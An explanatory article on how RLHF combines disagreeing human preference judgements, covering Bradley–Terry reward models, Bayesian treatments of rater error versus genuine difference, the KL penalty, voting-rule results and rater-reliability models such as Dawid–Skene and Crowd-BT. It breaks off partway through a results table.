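# Combining diverse human preferences with Bayesian models, and how KL regularisation shapes training on them

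## Preference data, reward models and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, which learn from a huge body of text to continue a passage one fragment of a word at a time. A model with only that training writes fluently but often unhelpfully. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score, the reward, and adjusts the model so that its answers score well. In November 2026, *Proximal Preference Optimization* still described RLHF as the dominant way to align language models with human preferences.

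The people who judge a model's answers, called raters, often disagree, but the training procedure needs a single score for each answer. Bayesian statistics offers ways to model who disagrees and why. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, a term in the training objective, then affects how much of the disagreement remains in the trained model. Whether any of it should remain depends on whether the raters want different things or are making mistakes about something they would all agree on after a second look.

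### How raters compare replies

The procedure took its modern form in 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that better fitted a short description of the task. They could also call the clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data.

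*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to text, using pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic had raters chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. They mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" meant, discarded the comparisons with the weakest stated preference, and weighted the rest equally.

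Choices like these affect how much disagreement the data contains before anyone fits a model to it. A vague criterion leaves room for disagreement, and discarding near-ties removes some of it. The replies being compared matter too. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model only produces secular replies, no comparison can record the difference. They sampled replies in sets of four from 21 language models, and on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one reply that leaned towards traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

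### From choices to a reward

Suppose that 100 raters compare replies A and B to the same prompt, and 80 prefer A. The population share, the fraction of raters who prefer A to B, is then *p* = 0.8. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each reply a reward *r* and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between the two:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

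Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding five points to both rewards leaves these chances unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero at the average score of replies their contractors had written.

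Maximum likelihood chooses the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If *d* is the gap between the two rewards, the log-probability of the 100 choices is 80 ln σ(*d*) + 20 ln(1 − σ(*d*)), and its slope with respect to *d* is 80 − 100σ(*d*). The slope is zero when σ(*d*) = 0.8, so *d* = ln 4, or about 1.39. With only two replies, the fitted model therefore reproduces the observed 80% share.

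If 80% of people prefer reply A to B and 80% prefer B to C, a Bradley-Terry reward model must predict that 94% prefer A to C, because the two reward gaps add up to 2.77. Real populations may not fit this prediction. When they don't, the best-fitting rewards rank replies by Borda score, the average rate at which people prefer a reply to the others.

Most replies in a real dataset turn up in only a few comparisons, so developers do not fit a separate number to each. They train a reward model: a language model whose last layer outputs one score instead of a prediction of the next word. Its parameters θ minimise

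$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the reply that the rater preferred and *y_l* the other one. This is the same log-likelihood as before, averaged over the dataset and with its sign flipped. The network can then score replies that no rater has judged. Bai and colleagues checked whether its gaps matched the rates at which raters actually chose one reply over another. For a model trained only on helpfulness data the match was very good, though they also found that reward models became less reliable at high scores.

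### Two readings of an 80/20 split

The 80–20 split in the example could come from error or from a real difference in preference. If it comes from error, all 100 raters prefer A, but each answers wrongly 20% of the time. A model that always gives A then serves everyone, and the 20 judgements for B carry no information about what anyone wants. If the difference is real, 80 people want A, 20 want B, and everybody answered correctly, so the same model gives one person in five a reply they did not want.

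Standard practice tends to treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Christiano and colleagues built a version of this into their formula by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice. In the example, this gives 0.8 = 0.9σ(*d*) + 0.05, which raises the estimated reward gap *d* from 1.39 to 1.61 on the same data.

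Many developers go further and replace the individual judgements with the majority judgement before training, so the 80 to 20 split enters the data as 100 to 0. No finite gap *d* is then the best fit, because σ(*d*) only approaches 1 as *d* grows without limit.

The count alone cannot settle which reading is right, and Bayes' rule shows why. For a hypothesis *H*,

$$P(H \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(\text{data})}$$

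*P*(*H*) is the prior, the belief before seeing the data. *P*(data | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The left-hand side is the posterior, the belief after seeing the data. In this example, the prior is 50% on each reading. A new rater picks A with probability 0.8 under both readings, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior stays at 50%, even after 100,000 raters.

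One of the 20 raters who chose B is asked again and picks B a second time. If the first choice was a slip, and slips are independent, the probability of a second B was 0.2; if the rater really prefers B, it was 1. The posterior probability that the rater prefers B is 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. When all 100 raters are asked twice, about 32 should change their answer if the disagreement comes from error, and none should if it comes from real differences in preference.

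Treating repeated judgements as independent is a big assumption, because someone who misread the prompt once may well misread it the same way again. Developers also seldom collect them. Stiennon and colleagues usually obtained one judgement per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

### How much raters disagree, and why

Three of the early papers report how often two people made the same choice:

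| Source | Who with whom | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Rater with rater | 72% | 28% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Rater with researcher, on a subset | 77% | 23% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced training data | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced none | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| Bai and colleagues | Rater with researcher | about 63% | about 37% |

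*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) misattributes both figures. It attributes 37% disagreement among raters to Ouyang and colleagues, and 23% disagreement between raters and researchers to Bai and colleagues. The 37% comes from Bai and colleagues, and the 23% comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who report it for raters who did not produce training data. The two figures also measure different things. Bai and colleagues did not select raters for agreement, whereas Ouyang and colleagues screened the contractors who produced their training data.

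Two raters drawn at random from the 80/20 example disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, which is in the middle of the measured range. The measured figures are averages, probably over a mix of near-unanimous and evenly split pairs.

Taking a majority vote can raise agreement whether raters disagree by mistake or because their preferences differ, so a rise doesn't show which reading is true. In the example, a single rater matches another randomly chosen rater 68% of the time, and a majority of three matches one 74% of the time, under either reading. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar rise, from 72% to 77%, in agreement with researchers when they took the majority of three raters. Better evidence for the error reading is that the researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that many of their differences were oversights, although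 colleagues can also persuade one another.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement over open-ended requests in two datasets where several raters had judged each pair of replies. Even with cases set aside where everyone had at most a slight preference, raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the replies were a factor in 14% and 24%. In one pair, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One reply described the server and the other acted as one, and it is hard to call either preference a mistake. The researchers inferred the causes themselves and agreed only moderately on which to assign. Their experiments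 with reward models are less open to doubt. Bradley–Terry models favoured one reply about as decisively on divided pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even after training on every individual judgement.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found similar evidence in a larger survey, which asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but in every country a substantial number leaned clearly to one side. Each person saw only 20 prompts, so chance accounts for part of that spread.

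The 80/20 example also leaves out the possibility that some raters may have no settled preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One had scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, when the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The inconsistency did not average out, since the less consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points less harmful than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results fit neither reading well, because one assumes errors around a stable taste and the other assumes stable tastes that differ.

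### The KL penalty

Once the reward model exists, training adjusts the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution over replies, the model in training is the policy, π. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stood beforehand, usually after some training on human-written examples. KL divergence measures how far one distribution *P* lies from another, *Q*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

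If the reference policy gives replies A and B half the time each, and the new policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, the divergence of the new policy from the reference is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.223, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a reply that has zero probability under the reference. It stays finite if the new policy merely drops a reply that the reference sometimes gives. For example, a policy that always gives A has a divergence of 0.693.

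The RLHF objective is expected reward minus β times this divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

If A has a reward of 1.39 and B has a reward of 0, then at β = 1 the policy that gives A 80% of the time scores 0.92 and the policy that always gives A scores 0.69. At β = 0.1, the first policy scores 1.09 and the second scores higher, at 1.32. The objective has an exact solution for any β, and its effect on minorities is a separate subject. Notation varies between papers. Halpern and colleagues write the weight on the penalty as 1/β, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.

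Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's replies similar to those on which the reward model performed well. Neither reason concerns disagreement between people. In their runs against one reward model, lowering the penalty coefficient β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the final KL divergence from 3.8 to 19. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". With divergences typically below 100, the penalty lowered their policy's reward by at most 0.1, a difference that moves a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%.

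KL divergence also has two other uses here, besides the penalty on the policy. The exact posterior of a Bayesian model is often impractical to compute, so statisticians approximate it with a simpler distribution that has a small KL divergence from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) adds a KL term to the reward model that pulls its internal representation of each input towards a fixed distribution, which narrows the range of rewards. Each of the three uses compares a different pair of distributions, and only the policy penalty involves a comparison with the model as it was before preference training.

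## Treating preferences as Bayesian evidence

A Bayesian model treats each judgement as evidence about something unknown, and the result depends on what that unknown is. In the 80/20 split, the unknown is which reply is better if the 20 raters who chose B made mistakes, but it is the population share *p* if they really prefer B.

### The 80/20 split, worked both ways

Suppose that one reply is better, that each rater independently picks it with probability 0.8, and that the prior gives each reply a 50% chance of being the better one. The posterior odds are then

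$$\frac{P(A \text{ better} \mid \text{data})}{P(B \text{ better} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{0.8^{80} \times 0.2^{20}}{0.2^{80} \times 0.8^{20}} = 4^{60}$$

or about 10³⁶ to 1. Every judgement for A multiplies the odds by 4 and every judgement for B divides them by 4, so only the lead of 60 matters. A count of 1,060 to 1,000 would give the same odds, even though a 20% error rate could hardly produce so even a split.

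Suppose instead that everyone has a settled preference, that the 100 raters are a random sample of the population, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before seeing the data. The posterior is then a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions, whose two parameters are the counts plus one. This gives Beta(81, 21), which has a mean of 81/102, or 0.79, and a standard deviation of 0.04.

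Both posteriors favour A. Even under the second model, the chance that most people prefer B is below one in a billion, so a developer who only wants the majority's choice between two replies need not decide which model is right. But the models treat the minority differently. With 10,000 raters split 8,000 to 2,000, the odds for A under the error model rise to 4⁶⁰⁰⁰. Under the second model, the estimate of *p* tightens around 0.80, which still represents the 20% who prefer B. More data reduces uncertainty under both models, but it removes the minority from the result only under the error model, because that model assumes disagreement is error.

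### The prior, the likelihood and the decision

Both calculations are cases of one formula. Write *U* for the preferences that the system should act on and *v_i* for the judgement of rater *i*. If the judgements are independent once *U* is fixed, then

$$P(U \mid v_1, \dots, v_n) \propto P(U) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(v_i \mid U)$$

The likelihood, *P*(*v_i* | *U*), describes how people judge when *U* is correct. We can assume a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, or use the Bradley–Terry model, in which errors are more common when two replies are close in quality. A more flexible likelihood gives each rater a hidden label for their cluster of values, with separate preferences for each cluster, so it no longer assumes a single optimum.

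The prior, *P*(*U*), can encode commitments that should not depend on how many people support them, such as respect for a basic right. But making a violation improbable protects the right only weakly. If the prior odds against A are a million to one because A violates someone's rights, a lead of ten judgements brings the odds back to even, since 4¹⁰ is about a million. A right that should hold against any majority needs a prior of exactly zero for violations, or a hard constraint on what the system may do.

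A decision rule then turns the posterior into an action. The simplest rule picks the most probable option, which is A under both models. Whether sampling from the posterior gives minorities more weight depends on what the developer samples. Drawing "the better reply" from the error model gives A virtually every time, and so does drawing "the reply that most people prefer" from the other model. Even though that second model is almost certain that most people prefer A, drawing the preference of a random member of the population gives B about 21% of the time.

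### When raters make the same mistake

The odds of 10³⁶ to 1 depend on the raters' errors being independent. Raters who work from the same instructions, or are misled by the same surface feature, can make the same mistake. Suppose the 100 raters form ten teams of ten, and everyone in a team gives the same answer. If eight teams choose A and two choose B, A has a lead of only six teams, and the odds fall to 4⁶, about 4,000 to 1.

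A small chance of a bias that affects all raters does more damage. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the pair is a trick case, in which 80% of people pick the worse reply, perhaps because it is longer. The data could then come from an ordinary case where A is better or a trick case where B is better, and the odds for A are 99 to 1 however many raters join. Length is a plausible cause of such a bias because it often played a part in the divided pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, although some people may genuinely prefer longer replies.

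### Voting rules as estimates of a truth

The idea that a vote can reveal a right answer goes back to Condorcet in the 18th century. He studied voters who rank any two candidates correctly with probability above one half. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrasted this view with another, in which preferences are personal and a vote should find a good compromise. They then asked, for a range of common voting rules, whether any model of independent, identically distributed errors would make the rule's result the most probable truth.

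Such a model exists for the Borda rule. With *m* options, each ranking gives *m* − 1 points to its top option, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero. Suppose that when option *w* is the right winner, the probability of a ranking is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives *w*. Multiplying these probabilities across raters adds the exponents, so the likelihood is highest for the option with the most points. The same construction works for any rule that awards points by rank, including plurality, which counts only first choices.

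Conitzer and Sandholm used a property of likelihoods to rule out other methods. If two batches of votes each make A the most probable winner, the combined batch must do so too, because the likelihoods multiply. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, can violate this. In their example, A wins in each of two batches of 13 votes. When the batches are combined, A has eight first choices and the other two options have nine each, so the rule eliminates A first. No model of independent errors can therefore justify single transferable vote as a way of finding the one right winner, although such a model does exist for finding the right ranking.

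Copeland's rule ranks options by how many majority contests they win. No model of independent, identical noise makes either its winner or its ranking the most probable truth. This bears on the practice of replacing individual judgements with the majority judgement before training, in which developers usually discard the minority judgements as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data produces Copeland's ranking. The result about noise models assumes that everyone ranks every option, but real raters compare only a few replies, so it is a reason for caution about the practice more than a refutation of it.

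All these results require independence. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without it, every voting rule is the maximum-likelihood estimator for some error model, because the model can give zero probability to any set of votes on which the rule would return the wrong answer. Even a good error model does not prove that a right answer exists. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a voting rule maximises the total of some utility function if and only if it is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some error model, so the same Borda count can be interpreted as an estimate of the right answer or as a compromise between people who want different things.

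### What a pooled Bradley–Terry model computes

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's pooled judgements ranks replies by Borda score, which is their average win rate in the data. Fitting stops when the model's predicted average win rate for every reply equals the one in the data. A reply's predicted average rises with its reward, so ranking replies by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the result for data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was.

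Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first reply | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

Adding up each reply's win rates gives B 1.4, A 1.2 and C 0.4. B therefore gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters put A first and A wins both of its majority contests. A would have come first if C had not been in the dataset, or if the judgements on each pair had been replaced with the majority judgement. The reply with the highest reward can thus depend on which other replies are in the data, and on a preprocessing step that few people would think of as a choice of voting rule.

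B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. The answer depends on how strongly people feel, which the comparisons do not record. If the larger group values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 1 and 0.5, B averages 0.94 and A averages 0.6. If the values are 1, 0.1 and 0 for the larger group and 0.8, 1 and 0.9 for the smaller, the rankings are the same, but A averages 0.92 and B only 0.46. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

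They also found that if the hidden variation acts like random noise, independent and with the same distribution for every reply, the fitted rewards do rank replies by average utility. Pooling is therefore fairly safe in that case, but it becomes risky when people differ more over some replies than others.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%. Including it then raises average utility by 3.2 units, but the pooled model learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong preferences would give the most influence to the people with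 the most extreme preferences.

The Borda rule also rewards lying. In the three-reply example, if slightly more than a third of A's supporters falsely rank B last, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on data from Bai and colleagues, whose annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. The researchers trained a reward model on all the comparisons without labels for which instruction applied. They then tested it on pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a model into producing harmful content. The pooled model preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data.

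They then trained models to output a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the pooled data. A developer could use such a drop to detect a hidden conflict, but could not determine the cause from the drop alone, because random error also widens the distributions. In another version, scoring replies by the low end of their distribution reduced the preference for harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

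Sometimes no set of rewards comes close to fitting the pooled data. If a third of raters rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Matching each share would take three reward gaps of ln 2, which add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any closed loop must add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same proportions to show this contradiction in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The best fit gives all three replies the same reward, as it would for a population with no preferences.

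Dong and colleagues also show that a more detailed internal representation can make this problem worse, because a reward model that distinguishes more replies has to fit more cycles. A cruder representation hides the cycles but loses real differences between replies. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and chatbot comparisons, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

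Asking each rater more questions would help identify the mix of preferences in a population. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that with one comparison per rater, a population that is indifferent between two replies looks the same as a population split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of rater types.

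### Combining different kinds of feedback

People also reveal what they want by demonstrating a task, giving a score, correcting a robot's arm or switching the machine off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all of these as choices from a set of options. Each option corresponds to some behaviour of the machine, and the person is more likely to choose options whose behaviour has a higher reward:

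$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(k\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(k\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Here *C* is the set of options, ψ(*c*) is the behaviour that option *c* stands for, and *k* measures how reliably the person picks the best option. (Jeon and colleagues write this coefficient as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With two replies as the options and *k* = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For an off switch, the options are pressing it, which stands for the machine staying where it is, and leaving it alone, which stands for the machine carrying on. A press is therefore evidence that stopping has the higher reward.

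If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed, their likelihoods multiply, whatever their type. Suppose the reward gap between A and B is either +1 or −1. One judgement from a rater with *k* = 1 changes the odds by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, and one from an expert with *k* = 2 changes them by *e*², or about 7.4. An expert's vote for A therefore exactly cancels two ordinary votes for B. The values of *k* replace explicit weights, and models of rater reliability are designed to estimate them from data.

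Jeon and colleagues also used the formula to decide which type of feedback to request next. In their test environments, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later. But the formula requires a list of everything the person could have chosen. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that this list may be infinite for a demonstration, which makes the formula hard to apply directly.

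*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops each their own likelihood. A rating depends on which thresholds the perceived quality falls between, and a stop becomes more likely as the agent's mistakes accumulate. A neural network estimates a mean and a variance for the reward of each action, and training adds up the log-likelihoods of all four types of feedback without hand-set weights. Across several simulated control tasks, learning from several types together gave better reward estimates than learning from one type alone, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment. The method assumes, however, that all the feedback reflects a single reward.

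### When the sources contradict each other

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose one source estimates a quantity at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and another estimates it at 10, also with a standard deviation of 1. If both have normally distributed errors and the prior is flat, multiplying the likelihoods gives

$$\text{mean} = \frac{0 + 10}{2} = 5, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1 + 1}} \approx 0.7$$

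The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7, smaller than either source's, but its mean is five of the sources' standard deviations away from both. Its standard deviation would be the same if the sources had agreed perfectly. If the model were right, a gap of 10 between the sources would occur less than once in 100 billion times, so the gap is strong evidence that the model is wrong. The posterior doesn't show this evidence, because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the data.

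The fault lies in the likelihood. A Cauchy likelihood, which allows large errors much more often, would give a posterior with two peaks, one close to each source. The density near 0 would be about seven times the density at 5. But someone would have to anticipate large errors to choose it. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that nobody can build a perfect model of human behaviour, so a method for combining rewards should cope with a wrong one. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may be trying to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat better and failing, and the data do not show whether her words or her choices are misleading.

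*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, compared two simple ways of handling such a conflict. In the paper, a robot infers what people want from the state of a room. An unbroken vase in the middle of the floor, for example, suggests that the people who walked there took care to avoid it. The robot also has an explicit task, such as going to a certain door. The inferred reward tends to conflict with the task because it usually favours leaving things as they are, whereas the task requires a change.

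One method added the two rewards. The other used the task reward as the centre of a Gaussian prior and updated it on the state of the room. Shah and colleagues note that this prior is wrong, even though the second method looks more principled. People give robots tasks because they want something changed, so the task reward should differ predictably from the reward that explains the room. The two methods performed about equally well in three small simulated environments, with some evidence that addition was slightly more robust.

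### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted a distribution over rewards that becomes broader when its sources conflict. This helps only if the system can do something with the uncertainty. Their rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of cakes and the number of slices of toast, so the expected reward of any plan depends only on the average weights. An agent that must act at once and will learn nothing more gains nothing from knowing the spread. An agent that can ask questions, or postpone irreversible steps, can use it. With such agents in mind, the researchers set out four desiderata:

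- **Robustness to separate errors.** Each source may be wrong about different features, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** If one source implies that Alice wants the cheapest flight and the other that she wants the fastest, the distribution should include rewards that favour the flights in between.
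- **Informativeness.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- **Balance.** The behaviour that each source favours should appear about equally often.

There is a trade-off between robustness and informativeness, because a method that treats agreement between the two sources as strong evidence will go wrong when both make the same mistake.

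Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, mixes the behaviours that the two rewards produce instead of averaging the rewards. It generates each sample in four steps:

1. Draw a mixing weight *b* between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
2. Simulate a set of runs. In each run, the agent pursues the first reward with probability *b* and the second otherwise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find one reward that explains the whole set of runs.
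4. Keep that reward and start again with a new *b*.

In the experiments, the researchers drew *b* from Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours values near 0 and 1. About 41% of draws give one source at least 90% of the weight, and only 13% fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The Gaussian method instead concentrates on the midpoint.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that every reward in the distribution leads to behaviour whose average features lie between those of the two sources. Following any of these rewards is therefore at least as good, by the true reward, as following the worse of the two originals. The method satisfies informativeness and balance, but it fails on robustness to separate errors, and it fails on intermediate trade-offs when the sources conflict over several features. A variant simulates runs from every feature-by-feature combination of the two rewards. It satisfies all four desiderata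 except informativeness, which it satisfies only in a weak form.

The researchers tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. An agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and none of these steps was reversible. The agent avoided actions that would impair its ability to pursue other rewards in the distribution. In one test, the first source strongly favoured cake, the second strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. Under the original method, the agent made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. Under the variant and the Gaussian method, it left the flour alone. The right choice depends on whether both strong preferences could be mistakes.

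The Gaussian method did worst when the sources agreed. One gave cake a weight of 1 and the other a weight of about 0.1, so both favoured baking. The Gaussian posterior had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that cake is bad, and the agent baked nothing. All the other methods baked the cake. In a third test, one source favoured toast and the other favoured cake, but the second source's rewards were on a smaller numerical scale. Adding the rewards always produced toast. Multitask Inverse Reward Design and its variant were the least likely to favour the source with the larger rewards, although they sometimes did nothing when making dough would have been better.

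These experiments used two sources, a few features and an environment whose rules the agent knew. Each sample also requires a complete run of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say could take too much computation to be practical in realistic settings.

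## Modelling how raters differ in reliability and in use of the scale

Most of the models so far give every rater the same error rate. In practice, some raters read both replies carefully, others click at random to finish sooner, and a few misunderstand the instructions and pick the wrong reply nearly every time. When a dataset records who made each judgement, a hierarchical model can give each rater their own parameters and estimate them together with the rewards. Those parameters might describe how often the rater errs, what they like, or how they use a scoring scale, and each is a different possible reason for a judgement that goes against the majority.

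### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The standard method comes from work on medical records, where observers can make mistakes about a patient and the true answer may be unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their model gives each rater a matrix that lists how often the rater gives each response for every possible true answer. Suppose a rater flags 95% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones. A flag from this rater multiplies the odds that a reply is harmful by 0.95/0.30, or about 3, and a "harmless" verdict divides them by 0.70/0.05, or 14.

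The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates these matrices. The documentation of Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, describes its two steps, which repeat until the estimates settle:

1. Use the current error rates to estimate how probable each possible true answer is for every question.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate every rater's error rates.

We can estimate raters' reliability without knowing any right answers by measuring how often they agree with each other. Suppose three raters compare many pairs of replies. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, and their errors are independent. The first rater then agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. Only two sets of accuracies produce these three agreement rates: 90%, 60% and 60%, or 10%, 40% and 40%. If we assume that raters do better than chance, only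 the first set is left. When the first rater picks A and the other two pick B, the odds are 9/1.5², or 4 to 1, in favour of A, although a majority vote would choose B.

Independence between raters' errors matters as much here as it did for voting. Two raters who share a misunderstanding will often agree with each other, so the model overestimates their accuracy.

### Reliability in the Bradley–Terry model

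The Dawid–Skene model treats each question separately. It cannot use the fact that a reply which beats B probably also beats anything worse than B. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, put reliability inside the Bradley–Terry model instead. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives rater *j* a probability η_j of reporting the true preference:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \eta_j\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1 - \eta_j)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

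With η = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With η = 0.5, the probability is one half whatever the rewards are, so the rater's judgements have no effect on the estimated rewards. With η below 0.5, the rater's preference for one response counts as evidence that the other has the higher reward.

If a contrarian rater has η = 0.1 and the rewards of A and B differ by 1.39, the rater picks B with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 when A is better, and 0.26 when B is better. A vote for B therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, the same as a vote for A from a rater with η = 0.9. This makes sense if the rater misread the question and has been picking the easier text instead of the harder one.

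Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters who made 4,000 judgements about 100 items, and measured the share of pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Average η of the raters | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from η = 1 for everyone | Crowd-BT, starting from a test on five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
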